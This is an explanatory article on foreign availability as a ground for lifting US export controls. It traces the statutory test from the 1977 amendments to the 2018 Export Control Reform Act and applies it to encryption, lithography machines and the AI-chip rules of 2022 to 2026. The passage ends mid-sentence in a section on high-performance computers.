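# Foreign availability as a test for export controls, from encryption to chipmaking tools

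## What foreign availability means and which goods it is applied to

Foreign availability means that a buyer can get a comparable good from a non-US source in enough quantity to make a US export control ineffective. An exporter who can show this has a case for lifting the control, because American companies lose sales while the buyer still gets a comparable good. Congress put a formal test for foreign availability into the Export Administration Act of 1979. Software companies used the argument against encryption controls in the 1990s, and since 2022 it has come up again in the dispute over whether the United States should restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China.

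### Export controls and licences

An export control requires a seller to get government permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are a typical example because the same hardware can train a translation program or run weapons simulations. How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials review applications. They refuse nearly all applications under a presumption of denial, so the requirement works as a ban. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale and approve some.

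Some controls apply to a whole destination, others to a use, such as making advanced chips, and others to particular buyers. The best-known list of such buyers is the Entity List. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it covers foreign persons and organisations whose activities are, or could be, contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A controlled country is one that US national security controls target, such as China. The chip rules mostly apply to Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China.

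An export control is unilateral if one country imposes it alone and multilateral if several supplier countries impose it together. The difference matters for foreign availability because the other supplier is often a company in an allied country whose government could stop the sale. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". The remark appears in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

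The United States can also act without the ally's cooperation. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods made abroad with US technology. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making chips for China's Huawei, on the ground that TSMC's factories rely on US equipment. The rule works on companies that have something to lose in the United States. CSIS noted that US officials did not expect to enforce a later extension of the rule against Chinese firms operating in China.

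### The argument in numbers

Suppose US law forbids a seller to ship 100 units to a buyer who can get 100 equivalent units from a company in another country. The control denies the buyer nothing, and the American seller loses 100 sales to a competitor, which can spend the revenue on improving its product.

How much a control denies a buyer depends on the quantity and quality of the foreign supply. If the buyer wants 100 units and the foreign company can make only 30, the control denies the buyer 70. If the company can make 100 but each does half the work, the buyer has the equivalent of 50, or less if the job does not divide well among many weak units. US regulations cover both points in their four criteria for foreign availability, which require the good to be available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality.

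The example also assumes that the buyer wants only 100 units. A buyer with work for 200 would buy 100 from each seller without the control, but can get only 100 with it. The control halves the work the buyer can do, even though the foreign product is just as good. Foreign supply defeats a control only to the extent that it replaces the forbidden units, so the foreign seller needs spare capacity or a way to add some. That capacity can grow. A company that makes 30 units this year may make 100 in three years, possibly in part because of customers it gained because of the control.

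Foreign availability does not include smuggled American goods or American chips that a Chinese company rents in a data centre abroad, because their source is American. Both weaken a control, but a government can respond with better enforcement or a wider rule. Those responses would not stop an independent producer in the buyer's own country.

### Encryption software

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Writing a good program takes skill, but once it exists anyone can copy it at almost no cost. One sound foreign product can therefore supply every buyer in the world, so there was little dispute about quantity. The debate was about whether foreign products existed and how good they were, and surveys in the 1990s counted hundreds of them. A similar count of Chinese chip designs would not show how many working chips any factory could produce.

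### Lithography machines

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine prints each layer by projecting a pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, using optics that shrink the image. Other machines then etch and deposit material, implant ions and measure the result. The cycle repeats dozens of times.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense array of lines is roughly

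k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. They hold a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, hence the name immersion DUV, and the water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, a value that optics working in air cannot reach. The floor is then 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, and working machines get to about 38.

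Chipmakers can go below that floor by multipatterning. They split one dense pattern into two or more sparse ones and print them in turn, so that the lines of the second exposure fall into the gaps left by the first. Each additional pass takes machine time and brings more etching and deposition, and the passes have to line up to within a few nanometres. A factory that works this way gets fewer good chips a month from the same equipment. According to CSIS, immersion DUV with multipatterning has been critical to the production of "7 nm" chips at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, including AI chips for Huawei. (The "7 nm" is the trade name of a generation and does not measure any part of the chip.)

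Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to print lines about 13 nanometres wide in one exposure. The light is difficult to produce and even more difficult to direct. A laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into a hot plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines keep its whole path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

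ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. ASML and Nikon of Japan sell immersion DUV machines, and Canon, also Japanese, sells simpler DUV models. Chinese companies are developing their own machines. Comparable quality is a matter of degree for these machines. An immersion machine can replace an EUV machine on some layers, but at a higher cost per chip and a lower output, and both drawbacks grow as the patterns get finer.

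### AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models, mainly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. What a customer buys under that name is an assembly of several products:

- The logic chip does the arithmetic. Its speed and power consumption depend heavily on how fine a pattern the factory can print.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the logic chip. With slower memory, the processor sits idle while it waits. When CSIS wrote, two South Korean makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominated the world market together with an American one, Micron. The industry analyst Dylan Patel has estimated, in a figure that CSIS cites, that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.
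- Advanced packaging joins the logic chip and the memory stacks on a base with very dense wiring.
- Fast links connect accelerators to one another, because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of them.
- Software translates a developer's program into instructions for the chip. Most AI developers have written their code for Nvidia's software, called CUDA, and moving it to another maker's chips takes work.

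A shortage of any one physical part limits how many finished products a company can build. A company with a million logic chips but memory for only half of them can build half a million accelerators. An estimate of foreign supply therefore has to track each part separately, and US officials have written separate controls for several of them.

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. TPP does not account for software, memory or the links between chips, so some of the rules also limit memory and links.

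### US controls on chips and tools, 2022 to 2026

The present controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised. The 2022 rule restricted sales of advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China, and sales of US equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. CSIS pointed out that a ban on chips achieves little if China can buy the machines to make its own. The tool controls were therefore, in effect, an attempt to prevent foreign availability of the chips.

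Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for China that stayed under the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company cut the speed of the links between chips, which the 2022 rule had used as a threshold, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS changed the test to total processing performance and performance density (performance relative to chip size), which caught both models. The change took effect on 17 November 2023, and the China-wide licence requirement of 2022 stayed in place, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. In the same period the United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking tools with its own.

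The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the next large package in December 2024, made up of *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and a companion rule that added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Until then Chinese firms could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes, and Huawei got most of its supply from Samsung. The new rules put a country-wide control on memory that delivers more than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. According to CSIS, in practice only HBM2, introduced in 2016, could still be sold to China, but not for use in AI chips.

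The December package also widened the foreign direct product rule to cover chipmaking tools containing even one chip made with US equipment, which included nearly every such tool in the world. Among immersion DUV machines, only those at or above the performance of ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i fell under the country-wide control. Companies exporting from countries with equivalent controls, in practice Japan and the Netherlands, were exempt. South Korean toolmakers were not exempt, and CSIS thought some of them were likely to fill orders that American firms had to refuse.

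The US both tightened and loosened its export controls in 2025. In January, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also imposed a licence requirement on the H20 chip, then in August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In September BIS extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies, but it soon suspended the change. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

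On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out on 15 January 2026, moving chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment. Total shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Exports to Chinese companies' operations outside China still face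 a presumption of denial.

The same document restates an older clause in the controls on chipmaking and supercomputing. Under that clause, officials review an application case by case if a foreign-made item outside those licence requirements performs the same function as the controlled one. The current chip rules therefore still treat foreign availability as a reason to look at an application more closely.

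The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with rented computing power. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully ship to it. Sellers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which is about 760 H200s. Commercial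 recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. The rule narrows the ways chip factories and packaging firms can show that a customer's design falls outside the controls, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

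The rule took effect on publication, 19 November 2026. It gives 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the companies in question and want to continue. A separate 30-day clause covers shipments already on their way, as Morrison Foerster points out. Two press accounts describe the rule's 90 days in ways its text does not support. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the whole rule takes effect after 90 days, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the 90 days are for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

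Over these four years the United States has tried to cut off one source after another: American chips, tools from Dutch and Japanese companies, Korean memory, and now American chips rented in third countries. Enforcement is imperfect, but even perfect enforcement would still leave China with the machines and chips its own companies make. The argument for lifting the controls because of foreign availability rests mainly on those products. The same argument succeeded, or seemed to, with encryption, which anyone could copy. Do lithography machines and AI accelerators lack the substitutes that encryption had?

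## The legal test and how its force has changed

US law once gave exporters a formal way to raise the question of foreign availability for a particular product. Congress built the procedure in four steps between 1977 and 1988. By 1988, if a good passed the test, the government had to lift the control on it within a fixed time unless the President intervened. The procedure now has little force. The regulation is still in print, but the statute behind it lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, and Congress repealed nearly all of it in 2018.

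### How Congress built the test, 1977 to 1988

When Congress passed the first peacetime export control law in 1949, the United States had a near-monopoly on advanced technology. Its allies were the main alternative source, and that year the United States enlisted them in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal group that agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. According to *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing*, a 1988 note in the Duke Law Journal, complete US dominance in dual-use technology ended around when Congress passed the Export Administration Act of 1969. That Act favoured more trade with communist countries but led to little permanent decontrol.

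Congress brought foreign availability into the law with the *Export Administration Amendments of 1977*. The President could no longer impose national security controls on goods that he determined were available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and comparable in quality to American ones. He could make an exception if he had adequate evidence that lifting the control would harm national security, but he then had to start negotiations with the supplier countries to end the availability. The restriction applied only if the President made a determination of foreign availability. The amendment gave exporters no way to start an inquiry, and a President who never looked into foreign supply could leave the control in place.

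Exporters went back to Congress, and section 5(f) of the *Export Administration Act of 1979* required the Secretary of Commerce to review continuously whether controlled countries could get controlled goods elsewhere, including from CoCom members. If they could get enough, of sufficient quality, to make the licence requirement ineffective, the Secretary could not require a licence while the goods remained available. The President could still keep the control, but the Secretary then had to publish the decision, the reasons for it and an estimate of its economic impact. If a committee of industry and government experts certified that a good had become available, the Secretary had to investigate.

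In 1979, the burden of proof lay with the exporter. A positive finding needed reliable evidence, such as a physical examination, expert opinion or intelligence, and an applicant's uncorroborated word was not enough. Congress reversed this in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*, when there was wide dissatisfaction with how the executive branch balanced trade against security. The Secretary had to accept an applicant's written claims if reasonable evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them. Catalogues, manuals, trade articles and photographs could serve as evidence.

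The 1985 amendments also replaced "sufficient quality" with "comparable quality", created an Office of Foreign Availability in the Commerce Department and put a time limit on the President's power to override a finding. These changes helped exporters, but Congress also found that Western technology had significantly strengthened the Soviet bloc's military industry, and that foreign availability "should be eliminated through negotiations and other appropriate means whenever possible". On this view, the government should respond to a positive finding with diplomacy before it considered lifting a control.

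The next revision came amid worry about the trade balance. The US surplus in high-technology trade had fallen from $26 billion in 1980 to $7 billion in 1985, according to figures in the Duke note. Others in Washington were angrier about allies that had let sensitive goods through to the Soviet Union. The trade act of 1988, *Public Law 100-418*, was a compromise between the two camps, but its provisions on foreign availability strongly favoured exporters:

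- The Secretary had to decide within four months of receiving a claim and publish the result within another month. If the Secretary missed the publication date, the licence requirement for the goods lapsed.
- The Secretary did not need the agreement of any other department, including Defense.
- Goods counted as available if a country that made or sold them did not restrict their export to controlled countries, or if the Secretary found its restrictions ineffective. The fact that the goods were on a multilateral control list was not enough to prove that the restrictions worked.
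- When a good came off the list, similar but less sophisticated goods had to come off too.

Congress was stricter still with controls that the United States kept alone. According to the official compilation *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations* (2001), a unilateral national security control expired after six months. The government could renew it for six months at a time if the Secretary had found that there was no foreign availability, or could renew it twice if the President was negotiating with other countries to make the control multilateral. The government therefore had to justify keeping a unilateral control, and the exporter did not have to prove anything.

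### The four criteria

Part 768 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, implements the test. A good must meet all four criteria.

| Criterion | Definition | Examples of evidence BIS accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | The country produces the item or can obtain it from a third country | Sales receipts, contracts, shipping documents, advertisements, eyewitness reports of the item in use, a statement by the maker that it can and would sell |
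| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Makers' names, lists of components and their origins, foreign patents, a report that the maker has no financial or administrative link to a US company |
| Sufficient quantity | Enough to make the control, or the refusal of a licence, ineffective; for a controlled country, enough to meet its military needs | Serial production, inventories, spare factory capacity, estimates of the country's needs, analyses of the world market |
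| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics given in the control list, does the same job with a similar technological approach, reaches similar performance thresholds, is about as durable and easy to maintain, and matches in anything else that matters to the control's purpose | A sample, manuals, users' records, comparisons by experts or laboratories, proof that the two items are interchangeable |

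One piece of evidence is seldom enough to show that a criterion is met. BIS combines the claimant's submission with its own information, including intelligence and technical analysis from other departments.

Production inside the buyer's country satisfies the first criterion, so a Chinese chip can count even if its maker never exports it. The second criterion concerns the supplier's location, but most of the accepted evidence is about the product itself. A claimant also has to describe how much the foreign item relies on US technology and which US-controlled parts it contains, because the United States may be able to stop a supplier that depends on American parts.

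Comparable quality is a demanding standard for chipmaking tools. Immersion DUV would probably fail as a substitute for EUV because it uses a different technological approach and has lower output. BIS also accepts comparisons of what two tools produce, which for lithography would be the finished chips. For AI accelerators, the last part of the definition could be decisive. If officials control accelerators because thousands of them together can train a large model, memory and the links between chips are relevant to that purpose, and a foreign chip that matches only the arithmetic speed is not comparable.

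The quantity criterion differs most from ordinary economic reasoning. Suppose a controlled country wants 100,000 units of an instrument a year, 2,000 of them for its armed forces, and a domestic company makes 5,000. The country is 95,000 units short, and the control badly hurts its civilian industry. The company's output still satisfies the criterion because it covers the military's 2,000 units. National security controls under the 1979 Act were meant to deny goods that would contribute significantly to a country's military potential. If the armed forces can get what they need elsewhere, American sales add nothing significant to that potential, however large the civilian shortage.

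This way of measuring helps an exporter most when military demand is small and easy to distinguish from civilian demand. It isn't clear that AI accelerators meet either condition. Armed forces can use models that civilian companies have trained, and an official who regards a country's whole AI industry as a military asset could estimate the military need at close to total demand. Part 768 contains no rule for such a case. BIS would ask the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to analyze the country's military needs, and the outcome would depend heavily on what they counted as military.

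### Controlled and non-controlled countries

The military measure of quantity applies only to controlled countries. For other countries, the quantity must be enough to make the control ineffective at achieving its purpose, whatever that purpose is.

The test also treats allied suppliers differently for controlled and non-controlled countries. A good is not ordinarily available to a non-controlled country that can get it only under a licence from a government that cooperates with the United States. If India could buy a Dutch machine only under such a licence, an American competitor could not cite the machine as foreign availability. For controlled countries, the 1979 Act also counted supply from cooperating countries. A Dutch machine that Chinese buyers could actually get was evidence that the joint control was not working.

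After a positive finding for non-controlled countries, the Secretary lifts the control on exports to all those where the good is available. For controlled countries, the State Department first had to take the proposal to CoCom, which had up to four months to review it. Non-controlled countries also have a faster procedure with looser criteria, though the list of goods eligible for it is empty. Under this procedure, the foreign good need only be of similar quality, meaning "substantially alike", and available without effective restrictions, with no separate quantity criterion.

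Part 768 is outdated in other places. It still refers to "the former COCOM regime", and its controlled countries include China, Russia and North Korea but also five countries that joined NATO in 2004 (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania).

### How long a control can outlast a finding

Suppose an American company makes an instrument for inspecting wafers, which it may not sell to China without a national security licence. A South Korean company sells a similar instrument to Chinese factories. The American company sends BIS model names, a technical comparison and figures for the Korean company's production and sales. If BIS accepts the claim on 1 January, the calendar in Part 768 runs as follows:

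- By 1 May, the Secretary of Commerce determines whether foreign availability exists.
- By 1 June, the Secretary publishes the result. If it is positive, the notice announces that the licence requirement has gone, that the matter is going to multilateral review, or that the President has decided to keep the control. The last of these is the national security override.
- If the President issues an override on 1 June, it lasts until 1 December. During those six months the United States has to negotiate with South Korea to end the sales.
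- Before 1 December, the President can extend the override by up to 12 months, after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress and determining that lifting the control would still harm national security. It then ends on 1 December of the following year.

If South Korea agrees to stop the sales, BIS can keep the control on exports to China and no longer requires a licence to export the instrument to South Korea. If the Korean instrument is still available to China, BIS must remove the control. The control can therefore last up to 19 months after the positive finding (one month before the notice and 18 under the override) and up to 23 months after BIS accepts the claim. Neither the amended Act nor Part 768 provides for a second extension.

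The actual delay can be longer because the four months start later under the regulation than under the statute. Under the 1988 law, they began when the Secretary received the claim. Under Part 768, they begin when BIS decides it has enough evidence to start an assessment, and BIS has no deadline for that decision. BIS can also reopen a finding if conditions change.

A company that has been refused a licence can ask BIS, within 90 days of the refusal, to assess foreign availability for that particular sale. If the company succeeds, the Secretary approves the licence for the items, countries and quantities in the application, but the general control stays in place. Exporters cannot use a series of such licences to defeat the control, because the Secretary will not approve any licence that would itself make the control ineffective.

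The override is meant to give the United States time to persuade another government to stop supplying the controlled country. This suits a Korean supplier better than a Chinese one, because if the source is a factory in China, the United States would have to persuade China to stop supplying itself. Those talks would almost certainly fail, and BIS would have to lift the control when the override ended. Applied as written, the test would therefore make controls hardest to keep where the buyer has learned to make the good at home.

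### From the 1994 lapse to the 2018 Act

The 1979 Act was temporary and expired on 20 August 1994. Congress revived it in November 2000, but it lapsed again on 20 August 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in effect under emergency powers, according to the 2001 compilation. BIS could therefore keep using Part 768, as it did for its 2015 finding on plasma etchers. But for more than 23 of the 24 years before August 2018, the procedure depended on presidential orders, and no statute in force obliged the Secretary to lift a control.

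The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) then repealed nearly all of the 1979 Act. Its *Statement of policy* (2018) opens with a principle from the old law, that the United States should use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact and only to the extent necessary. A later clause adds that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective at keeping those items from end users. This clause is the closest ECRA comes to the old rule, but it does not require anyone to lift a control.

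ECRA contains one other remnant of the test. It directs the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items are available in quantities that make a control ineffective, and a mechanism for responding when they are. Congress left the design of both to the department and did not carry over the four-month deadline, the ban on requiring a licence after a positive finding, the time limit on the override or the six-month expiry of unilateral controls.

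The chip controls illustrate the effect of losing that last provision, which has no equivalent in ECRA. Under the 1988 rule, a unilateral national security control imposed on 7 October 2022 would have expired in April 2023 unless renewed. The government could probably have renewed it, since it was negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking tools and Chinese AI chips were then far behind. But it would have had to report its reasons to Congress before every renewal. After April 2024, it could have kept a control that was still unilateral only if it had a current finding that no foreign substitute existed.

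Foreign supply also matters in ECRA's provisions on emerging and foundational technologies, which are those essential to national security that existing controls do not yet cover. When officials identify such technologies, they must consider how far foreign countries have developed them, how controls would affect their development in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread. Foreign development does not bind their decision. The government must also propose the technology to the relevant multilateral group. If that group has not listed it after three years, officials may decide whether national security justifies continuing the control alone.

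### Whether anyone can compel a review

Under Part 768 of the export regulations, any party can still file a claim at any time asking BIS to assess whether it should lift a control, and BIS decides whether the evidence justifies starting an assessment. In June 2026, *§ 768.1 Introduction* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still cited sections 5(f) and 5(h) of the 1979 Act as the authority for Part 768. Congress has repealed both sections, but a savings clause in ECRA keeps the existing export regulations in force until the government changes or revokes them.

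The Part 768 procedure excludes encryption items that the government moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. It also applies only to controls imposed for national security reasons, so it may not cover AI accelerators. When BIS created the control-list entry for advanced AI chips in 2022, it gave regional stability and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies study of US export controls, classes both as foreign policy controls. BIS controls advanced lithography machines for both national security and regional stability. Even if a claim about one of those machines succeeded, BIS could remove the national security control and still require a licence for regional stability.

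Exporters have little recourse in the courts. Congress exempted the old Act from the ordinary rules on judicial review of government decisions, and the limited review it added in 1988 did not make foreign availability findings generally open to challenge. The 1988 law partly made up for this by ending the licence requirement automatically if a notice was late, so an exporter did not have to sue over the delay. Part 768 has no such penalty, so BIS can now miss its deadline and keep the control.

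ECRA contains a similar exemption from judicial review. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency has plainly exceeded its legal powers, but the second kind rarely succeeds. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington required Federal Express to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory statutory limit, and ruled against the company. The Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel faced the same standard when it tried to get off the Entity List.

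An exporter with strong evidence of foreign availability would now have trouble identifying a legal limit that BIS had violated. The 1979 Act set such a limit by stating that the Secretary "may not" require a licence after a positive finding. Current law states that some controls are generally less effective, but this does not prohibit BIS from imposing them. The exporter can appeal a negative finding within the Commerce Department, but not a presidential override. In practice, nobody outside the government can compel a review or get a court to reconsider the evidence.

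### Foreign availability in multilateral lists

CoCom never had a procedure like the American one. Its members built their lists from national proposals, and in 1978 they agreed on criteria for strategic goods, which the National Academies study summarises. One criterion covered goods in which the target countries were so deficient that they could not close the gap within a reasonable time in a war. A country that had learned to make such a good would no longer fit that description. CoCom also had to respond when newly industrialising countries began to produce listed goods, either by dropping those goods or by bringing the new producers into the system. An American override is supposed to settle the same choice through negotiation.

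The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of about forty states, took over from CoCom in 1996 and uses foreign availability in choosing what to control. To be controlled, a dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members should then consider whether the item is available outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and whether another regime already controls it.

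Wassenaar's members consider supply from outside the group, while the American test covers supply from outside the United States. The Netherlands and Japan are members, so their lithography machines do not count as foreign availability under the Wassenaar criteria, though machines from China, a non-member, do. But foreign availability is one of several considerations, and members have no deadline for acting on it. They also change the control list by consensus, so a single government can keep an item on it even when Chinese factories make an equivalent.

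## Government findings on particular goods, from personal computers to plasma etchers

The Commerce Department began assessing dozens of goods for foreign availability in the 1980s. Its most disputed finding ended the controls on a class of personal computers in 1989. The procedure then went unused for about 20 years, until an industry association asked the department in 2014 to assess plasma etchers, a type of chipmaking machine. The department agreed that China had comparable etchers of its own, and the control had ended by September 2016. Etching tools were controlled again in 2022 and 2023.

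### The first assessments

By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments of foreign availability and completed nine, according to *Export Controls* (1988), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress.

| Result | Goods |
|---|---|
| Foreign availability, control lifted | Automatic wafer saws; uncooled infrared laser detectors |
| No licence needed under the existing rules | Floppy disks; two kinds of spectrometer |
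| No foreign availability | Step-and-repeat mask aligners; hard disk drives; aerial film; digital office telephone switches |

Step-and-repeat mask aligners, an early type of lithography machine and a forerunner of today's disputed chipmaking tools, were among the first goods to fail the foreign availability test.

The count of two positive findings in nine understates how often the department's staff found foreign supply. Ten more cases, all with positive initial findings, were waiting for a decision after the Defense Department had commented on them. One had waited more than three years. Defense officials often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one, so negative findings were easier to publish. By January 1988 four more cases had been decided in exporters' favor, covering controllable-pitch propellers, wire bonders (which attach fine wires to chips), jig grinders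 (precision machine tools) and a weedkiller.

The Commerce Department had set itself a limit of 90 days, but the nine completed cases took 16 months on average. Gathering the evidence and drafting an assessment took a median of seven months, because data on foreign products were hard to get and the office had few analysts. Commerce then argued with the Defense Department, partly over access to case files. Commerce let Defense officials read the files at Commerce but refused to copy whole files for them, and Defense said it lacked the resources to go and read them. Commerce complained that Defense was withholding information too. In four cases Defense recommended that the President override a positive finding. President Reagan declined to do so for wire bonders, jig grinders and 16-bit microcomputers.

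GAO studied the procedure and did not judge whether any finding was correct, though it thought the evidence in the files was probably the best the department could realistically get. The audit is therefore good evidence of how officials handled claims, but not of how well they measured foreign supply.

The cases were also a selected group. Companies and trade associations brought 10 of the 35, and committees of industry and government experts brought another seven. GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987), a summary of testimony to Congress that March, reported that few companies had asked for a finding and that the 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products. Companies said they would not use the programme actively unless it led to decontrol. An exporter has little reason to file a claim it expects to lose,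 or to submit evidence that a foreign product is poor. The share of positive findings is therefore a poor guide to how many controlled goods had foreign substitutes.

### Personal computers

American computer makers had been pressing for looser controls for years. Lachica (1987), *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls*, reported that the Commerce Department was surveying the world supply of 16-bit machines at the companies' request. The CoCom allies relaxed their limits on such computers that October. More capable machines of the AT class, named after a 1984 IBM model, remained controlled, and the two departments argued about them for 18 months.

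On 18 July 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced a positive finding of foreign availability for personal computers. An official said that suppliers in 11 countries sold similar computers and that factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were assembling them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989). *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*, published in Physics Today that September, reported that Mosbacher also counted 70 vendors outside the CoCom countries. The Soviet bloc had bought machines made in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China. A British company was also building a factory in Soviet Armenia that might produce 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year, and the British government had refused to submit the project to CoCom for review.

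Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly objected the next day, saying that American sales would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". If he was right, the computers the bloc could already get were either too few or not good enough. The published evidence did not settle this, because Mosbacher's figures covered countries and vendors but not how many machines each vendor sold. But the bloc's own assembly plants were strong evidence of a supply that no Western government could stop.

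Other current and former defence officials argued that the computers were militarily useful. They said networks of them could speed up research and logistics, and one former official said that US forces used the Apple II to plan the targeting of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe. Even if true, these claims do not settle the question of availability, because a good can be important to an army that already has another source for it. Under the law, concerns about military usefulness were a matter for the national security override, which President Bush did not use. The White House said he supported Mosbacher.

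The 1988 law let Mosbacher act without Cheney's consent. His order took effect on 15 August 1989 and covered stand-alone machines with up to about 5 megabytes of main memory and 165 megabytes of total storage. By then the department had added laptops and more powerful IBM models, according to the newspaper article *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold to Soviets*. CoCom lifted its own restrictions from the same day, according to COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989). The process took four weeks from the announcement, compared with eight months for CoCom's approval for wafer saws two years earlier.

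Politics accounted for much of the speed. The United States was the only CoCom member still opposed to selling these computers to the bloc. President Bush had just promised Poland and Hungary more trade in high technology, and a National Research Council panel had recommended in December 1988 that the government drop controls on most computers. Commerce officials told Physics Today that the panel's report influenced Mosbacher. The finding gave him the legal means to lift the control, but the administration already had several reasons to do so, and it is hard to say how much the finding affected the decision.

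### High-performance computers and controllability

No single speed made a computer dangerous, so officials set a limit and required licences for faster machines. After a finding of foreign availability, they could raise the limit without abolishing the control. In the early 1990s Steven Goldman, director of the Office of Foreign Availability, announced a rise from 12.5 to 67 million theoretical operations per second, according to Tech Monitor. The change did not automatically apply to the communist and formerly communist countries on CoCom's list. Goldman said the United States would try to persuade its allies to agree. US law required it to act alone if they did not do so within four months.

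The next large increase, in 1995, was based on a study that the government had commissioned from outside. According to CCIA (1997), a trade association of computer and communications companies, the study was meant to find out what level of computer technology existed abroad and what level the United States needed to control for national security. A workable speed limit has to lie between those two levels. Suppose buyers can get machines with a speed of 5 regardless of US controls, and the weapons research that worries officials needs at least 8. A limit of 6 or 7 covers the machines needed for that research without requiring licences for machines that buyers can get anyway. If the freely available speed rises to 10 two years later, any limit low enough to cover the research machines also requires licences for machines that buyers can get anyway.

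Foreign producers are only one reason why a machine may be beyond a government's reach. The studies of high-performance computers in the 1990s also asked whether a machine was controllable, meaning whether officials could realistically keep it from a buyer or know where it was. They considered:

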